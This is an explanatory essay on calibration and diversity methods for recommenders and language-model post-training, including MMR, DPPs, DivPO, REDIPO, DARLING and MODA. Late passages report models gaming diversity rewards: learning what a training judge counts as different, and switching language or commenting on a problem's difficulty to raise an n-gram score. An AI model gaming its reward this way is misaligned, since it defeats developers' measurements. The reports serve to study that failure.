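Popularity is the wrong target for questions of fact because the model would repeat common misconceptions. Xiao and colleagues accept this limit and intend preference matching only for prompts without a single correct answer. Uncertainty about a fact doesn't justify sampling answers either. If the evidence makes a claim 70% likely, a model that answers yes 70% of the time and no otherwise is right 58% of the time, by the same arithmetic as in Steck's example. It would do better to say the claim is about 70% likely.

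For variety among correct answers, however, a rule can set the target mix. In the method by Li and colleagues, which they tested mainly on hard optimization problems, each sampled solution's target share grows with its verified quality, regardless of how many people would propose it.

Whether an answer counts as fact or opinion depends on what the user asks. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) uses questions from the game show Family Feud, where contestants guess what 100 people answered. For one question, 49 people said magazines, 43 said newspapers and 4 said road signs. The popular answers are correct by definition, because the contestants are asked what people say. The same shares wouldn't tell us which of the three has the most readers.

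### When the user gets one reply

A user may not see the whole mix, even if it is well chosen. Steck's viewer sees seven romances and three action films side by side, whereas a chatbot session may be a single reply. A language model that gives two answers in a 60:40 ratio is calibrated over many conversations, but someone who asks once gets one of them and may not learn that the other exists. *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention* (2023) considers a milder form of this problem in recommenders. It argues that each session should have the right mix, because a user may leave after one badly unbalanced session, before the recommendations average out.

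The closest counterpart to Steck's list is a reply that contains several answers. For a contested question, the reply could describe the main positions and state roughly how many people hold each. As the coin example suggests, this may be easier for a model than sampling answers in the right proportions.

Both targets in the experiments by Dierking and colleagues exclude such replies, because they set the share of 4s to zero, and 4 is the score for an answer that gives both sides real weight. In the run on autonomy and group loyalty, most of the improvement came from reducing the share of 4s from 24% to 14%. Some of those answers may have avoided the question, but the measure doesn't distinguish them from balanced accounts of both views.

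## Diversity rewards and re-ranking

Calibration needs a target mix, but for many requests nobody can say what the right mix would be. For example, there is no correct share of bedtime stories that should include dragons. Diversification only requires the items or answers to be good and to differ from one another.

### Re-ranking a recommender's list

A system that scores items one at a time ignores what else is on the page. *CAViaR* (2023) describes how, in Facebook's video recommendations, a large enough catalogue puts very similar videos at the top. The session as a whole can then suffer, even though the user would probably have engaged with each video on its own. Engineers can fix this by re-ranking, which means choosing the list differently without changing the scores.

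Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) builds the list *I* one item at a time. At each step it adds the item *i* with the highest value of

$$(1-\lambda)\,s(i) \;-\; \lambda \max_{j \in I} \mathrm{sim}(i,j)$$

The first term is the item's score and the second is its similarity to the closest item already on the list. Suppose a user's best candidates are two clips of the same goal, with scores of 0.90 and 0.88, and a cooking video with a score of 0.70. The clips have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.10 to the cooking video. With λ = 0.3, MMR picks the first clip and then compares the other two. The second clip gets 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.33 and the cooking video gets 0.7 × 0.70 − 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.46, so MMR ranks the cooking video second.

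A determinantal point process (DPP) evaluates whole sets instead. It gives each set a probability proportional to the determinant of a matrix built from the items' scores *q* and their similarities. For two items with similarity *s*, the determinant is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} q_1^2 & q_1 q_2 s \\ q_1 q_2 s & q_2^2 \end{pmatrix} = q_1^2\, q_2^2\, (1-s^2)$$

If the items are identical, *s* is 1 and the determinant is zero, however high the scores. The two clips get 0.90² × 0.88² × (1 − 0.95²) = 0.061, while the first clip and the cooking video get 0.393, so the second pair is more than six times as likely. With three or more items, the determinant also accounts for redundancy that pairwise comparisons miss. If a video is an even blend of two unrelated videos on the list, its similarity to each in MMR is only 0.71, but the determinant of all three is zero. As with calibration, systems usually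 build the set one item at a time.

*Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes* (Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of a DPP on live traffic to YouTube's home page. The researchers trained the DPP on examples of users' preferences and report substantial immediate and longer-term increases in engagement. They also warn that such a model can make recommendations seem worse if its definition of diversity doesn't match what users perceive as diverse.

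*Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes how Pinterest used determinantal point processes (DPPs) to diversify search results and recommendations along several dimensions, including skin tone. Diversity rose significantly, with a neutral to positive effect on measures of usefulness, though these results come from Pinterest itself. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues, 2025) is more cautious, and still describes diversifying without hurting business results as a significant challenge for the industry.

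MMR and DPPs make each list more varied, but a shop using either could still show every customer the same list. Engineers can spread consumption over more items by penalizing popular ones, for example by subtracting from each item's score an amount that grows with its past sales. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation, such a penalty left sales less concentrated than the standard filter did.

A penalty on popular items can correct how often a less popular item is recommended without getting it to the users who prefer it. In the earlier example with a superstar title S and a long-tail title L, L is the best choice for 24% of users, but the system recommends it to only 16%. Subtracting 0.29 points from S's score would raise L's share to 24%. But because the system would still have little information about who likes L, about 40% of the users who got L would have enjoyed S more.

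### A separate setting for variety

For language models, the most direct change is to the training objective. The KL penalty in RLHF combines two terms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

*H*(π) is the policy's entropy and *H*(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy gives answers that the reference rarely gives. Because β multiplies both, a developer can't encourage variety without also pulling the model towards the reference. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, separate them. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, keeps β for the cross-entropy and gives the entropy its own weight α. The optimum becomes

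$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\; e^{\,r(y)/\alpha}$$

Setting α = β gives ordinary RLHF or DPO, and setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives Xiao and colleagues' first version of preference matching. The next table applies the formula with β = 0.1 to the earlier case in which 60% of raters prefer answer A.

| α | A's share, even reference | A's share, reference 99:1 against A |
|---|---|---|
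| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF) | 98.3% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 47% |
| 1 | 60% | 49% |

Raising α keeps the majority's answer from dominating, but it also weakens the reference's influence. This can be harmful, because the reference's low probabilities also keep out gibberish. At α = 1, if two texts have equal rewards and one is a million times less likely than the other under the reference, it becomes only four times less likely.

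This may be one reason why quality fell at high α in the experiments. Slocum and colleagues suggest another reason, that some disagreement among raters is just noise. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset the researchers used, and strong optimization filters out noise much as a majority vote does. The researchers got the best results with α between β and 1.

The baseline was DPO with a higher sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random. This adds variety but soon produces nonsense. In one example at a temperature of 1.4, a two-sentence story broke down into fragments of code. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the distribution over whole answers, which preserves their ranking by probability.

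On a 7-billion-parameter model, it gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than raising the temperature, on all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. It beat more refined sampling methods on six of the nine. With 128 attempts per problem, it solved 10% more of the hard problems in GSM8K than DPO. DPO remained best on the easy and medium problems, where a model gains less from trying different solutions.

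### Choosing preference pairs for variety

A developer can also keep DPO's formula and change which answers the model learns from. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called DivPO. For each prompt, the model writes many answers and a reward model scores them. If the scores run from 0 to 10 and the threshold ρ is 30%, answers above 7 count as good and answers below 3 as poor. DivPO takes the rarest good answer as the preferred one and the most common poor answer as the rejected one. Rarity can be measured by an answer's probability under the model, by how unusual its words are, or by another language model's judgment.

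In the first test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had to invent people with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The original model called more than 10% of them Astrid. On average, 24% of the details were unique before training, 9% after DPO with newly sampled pairs and 54% after the same training with DivPO, at about the same quality. However, the model was trained and tested on the same single prompt, and every correctly formatted answer earned the same reward, so there was almost no trade-off between variety and reward.

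In the second test, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With ρ = 30%, DivPO produced 75% more distinct words than DPO, but its quality score was 6% lower. The gain shrank when the original Llama model turned the word lists into stories. Stories based on DivPO's lists contained 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's lists and only 6% more than those based on the original model's own lists.

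DivPO can only select from what the model writes, and post-training may have made some good answers so rare that they never appear among the candidates. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) introduces REDIPO, which therefore also draws answers from the base model. These often ignore instructions or contain unsafe material, so the post-trained model rewrites them in its own style, and automatic filters remove the unsafe and low-quality ones. REDIPO then pairs answers that have similar reward scores, marks the more distinctive one in each pair as preferred, and trains the model on these pairs with ordinary DPO. An answer's distinctiveness is one minus its similarity to the closest other answer, the same comparison used in MMR.

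The main test was NoveltyBench, which counts how many of a model's ten answers to a prompt are meaningfully different.

| Model | Base model | Assistant before training | After DivPO | After REDIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

REDIPO raised the count by 134%, 33% and 44%, while DivPO changed it by 0%, −6% and −4%. REDIPO closed 55% to 72% of the gap to the base model, though some of the base model's distinct answers are presumably bad. When the researchers chose pairs at random from the filtered answers, Olmo 3 reached only 5.76, so most of the improvement came from preferring distinctive answers.

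The performance losses were moderate and uneven. On a ten-point test of conversation quality, Qwen3 fell from 7.45 to 7.04, while the other two models improved slightly. Llama's accuracy on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, fell from 74% to 68%. All three models fulfilled a smaller share of harmful requests (Llama's share fell from 22.5% to 19.2%), but these differences are within the margin of error. They are good evidence that REDIPO doesn't make models much less safe, but they aren't evidence that it makes them safer.

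Training for diversity can also make a model much less safe, and a diversity score alone would miss this. DDPO, another method, gives more weight to pairs in which the preferred answer is unusual. On Qwen3 it produced 6.83 distinct answers, compared with 5.88 for REDIPO on the same prompts. But the model then fulfilled 29.6% of harmful requests, compared with 7.5% after REDIPO and 4.2% before either method was applied.

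### Rewarding an answer for differing from the others

Reinforcement learning can reward variety directly, since algorithms like GRPO already sample several answers to each prompt. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, which uses a classifier to group the sampled answers by meaning, then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it. If six of eight answers express the same idea, each of the six differs from two of the other seven, so its score is multiplied by 2/7, or about 0.29. An answer with a unique idea keeps its full score.

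If quality scores are positive, multiplying them by diversity scores can let a unique answer beat a common one that is three times as good. The result also depends on where the reward model's zero lies, which preference data don't determine. In practice, adding the two scores after putting them on a common scale worked about as well.

The table shows results for Llama models trained on 10,000 everyday requests. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, in which another language model compares their answers with those of a fixed baseline model.

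| Model and training | Distinct answers out of ten | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, before training | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 43.5% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| 70 billion parameters, before training | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

For the smaller model, DARLING produced 2.6 times as many distinct answers as GRPO but only 4% more than the model before training, so it mostly prevented a loss of diversity. For the larger model, it produced 44% more than the model before training. On a set of hard prompts, the smaller model's win rate was 31.1% with DARLING and 33.9% with GRPO, a difference within the margin of error.

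One example suggests a drawback that these scores may not reflect. A user asks for one place to buy a wallet and says that the reasoning isn't necessary. Before training, the larger model's answer was "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, its answers included three different shops, but each came with several lines of reasons.

Some of DARLING's gain depended on removing a step from GRPO, which normally divides rewards by their spread within each group and so magnifies tiny, possibly random differences between answers. DARLING's count for the smaller model was 3.35 with that step and 5.49 without it. Removing the step from ordinary GRPO raised the count only from 2.08 to 2.28, so the diversity reward was still necessary.

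*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MODA, a method that gives the model a numbered role, such as "You are role 3", without saying what the role involves. During training, six roles answer each prompt. A reward model checks whether each answer reaches a threshold based on the original model's answers to that prompt. Answers that pass earn a bonus for their distance from the closest of the other five answers, the same comparison as in MMR, so the roles have to cover different good answers. Without a role, the model answers as usual, which suits questions with one right answer.

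The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, with variety measured by embedding distance.

| Training | Distance, open-ended requests | Distance, NoveltyBench | Quality, NoveltyBench | Accuracy on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, reasoning off | 0.132 | 0.224 | 4.58 | 62.9% |
| DivPO, reasoning off | 0.274 | 0.380 | 4.87 | 66.2% |
| MODA, reasoning off | 0.482 | 0.470 | 5.47 | 73.2% |
| None, reasoning on | 0.136 | 0.258 | 4.90 | 75.8% |
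| DivPO, reasoning on | 0.200 | 0.327 | 5.06 | 71.7% |
| MODA, reasoning on | 0.909 | 0.800 | 3.39 | 76.8% |

With reasoning off, MODA increased the variety of answers to open-ended requests by 265% over the original model and by 76% over DivPO, and quality on NoveltyBench also rose. With reasoning on, variety rose much further, but quality on NoveltyBench fell by 31%. The distance of 0.909 is also a warning sign, because answers to entirely different requests were about that far apart in Jiang and colleagues' data, although they used another embedding model. Some of MODA's answers may therefore have had little to do with the question. The general tests can't rule this out, because the model wasn't given a role in them.

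Part of MODA's improvement comes from its role instructions and doesn't need training. Its distances were 77% higher than those of the original model with the same instructions, so the instructions alone would give a distance of about 0.27, about the same as DivPO. The rise in general accuracy may mainly reflect the model learning to answer in the expected form, because more than four fifths of it came from two multiple-choice tests on which the original model had done unusually badly with reasoning off.

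DivPO's results vary widely across comparisons. It doubled the distance between answers in MODA's tests and made no real difference in REDIPO's. In DARLING's tests, it left the model less varied than before, but still far more varied than GRPO did. Researchers who propose a new method have little incentive to tune an older one, but that can't fully explain the differences, since three of the people behind DARLING had also worked on DivPO. The results probably depend a good deal on the training prompts and on how rarity is measured.

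### Which differences count

One example in *Forty Shades of Blue* is a request for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MODA's six roles named six different books, but four have similar titles: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, looks for hidden repetition of this kind in stories' emotional arcs (how the mood changes) and types of opening. Both still collapsed after training with methods meant to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that training exploits and amplifies preferences hidden in the reward. For instance, if a reward model slightly favors hopeful endings, training with a diversity bonus could produce stories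 with new characters and places that nearly all end hopefully.

The finding limits what we can conclude from the five methods' reported gains, though it doesn't show that all five fail equally. An embedding distance of 0.48 could reflect new plots, new settings or a new tone. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) likewise objects that such measures don't specify which properties of a story are worth preserving. Even Karouzos and colleagues, who showed that wording can diverge while meaning converges, measured meaning with a general embedding.

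Lee and colleagues found the same problem in math, where real differences are easier to define. They tested DIVER, a training method that rewards correct solutions for differing in wording or in their equations. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the wording reward kept its variety of wording, but the number of distinct approaches in 16 correct solutions fell to 1.5, lower than after ordinary GRPO. In the later part of training, 81% of the increase in textual variety came from solutions that used the same approach.

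Rewarding different approaches directly didn't help either. During training, the researchers had a language model judge group the solutions by approach, and they gave a larger reward to solutions in small groups. Variety still fell during training, by 18% as measured by that judge and by 38%, to below GRPO's level, as measured by a second judge not used in training. The trained model had apparently learned what the first judge would count as different.

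Models can game cruder measures of diversity in more obvious ways. In a variant of DARLING, Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that no other answer contained. On math problems, the model raised its score by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was. MODA includes penalties for changing language, excessive length and mentioning the role. When diversity was the only reward, MODA's answers became the most varied of all, but its accuracy in the numbered roles collapsed.

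A developer can reduce the risk by testing with measures that weren't used in training, though the results are often disappointing. On open-ended requests with reasoning off, MODA raised embedding distance, the kind of measure it was trained on, by 265%. Diversity rose by 18% when measured with a separate classifier trained to tell whether two answers imply each other. The scales aren't directly comparable, but the second figure is a useful check on the first.

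### From one list to separate answers

Re-ranking works for a chatbot if the chatbot shows several options. A developer could draw 16 answers to each request, score them and use MMR to choose three. This takes more compute, but the main obstacle is that all 16 may express the same idea, and MMR can't choose an answer that a narrowed model never writes. REDIPO avoids this problem during training by taking candidates from the base model, and a chatbot could in principle do the same when answering.

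The model can also write all the options in one reply, so that its earlier suggestions are in context when it writes the later ones. Verbalized Sampling is one way to ask for this, and *Forty Shades of Blue* mentions a form of reinforcement learning that trains models to do it. But prompting alone has limits. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that assistants' stories were substantially less varied than those of base models, whether the prompt simply asked for a story, asked the model to brainstorm first, or asked for several different stories in one conversation.

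If each user gets one answer, the variety has to come from differences between conversations, but a model can't avoid repeating answers from conversations it has no access to. If a model chooses at random among ten equally good ideas, ten users will get 6.5 different ideas on average, whereas a list of ten could include them all. DivPO, REDIPO and DARLING can make the distribution flatter, but they can't prevent these repeats because each answer is still drawn independently.

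Numbered roles could do some of that. If an assistant used a different role in each successive conversation, six users with the same request could receive six different answers, even if each role always produced the same one. This is perhaps the closest a chatbot that gives one answer at a time can come to re-ranking. But users would be assigned an answer arbitrarily instead of choosing one from a diversified list.

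Recommenders that show a list can also learn how much variety people want. If viewers regularly skip a second clip of the same goal and play a cooking video instead, the system can learn that the second clip was redundant. A chatbot that shows one answer at a time gets no such signal, except when someone asks for another version. Its developers therefore have to decide in advance which answers count as different, using embeddings or classifiers that the model can learn to exploit. Sometimes offering a few options would let developers use people's choices to correct those measures.
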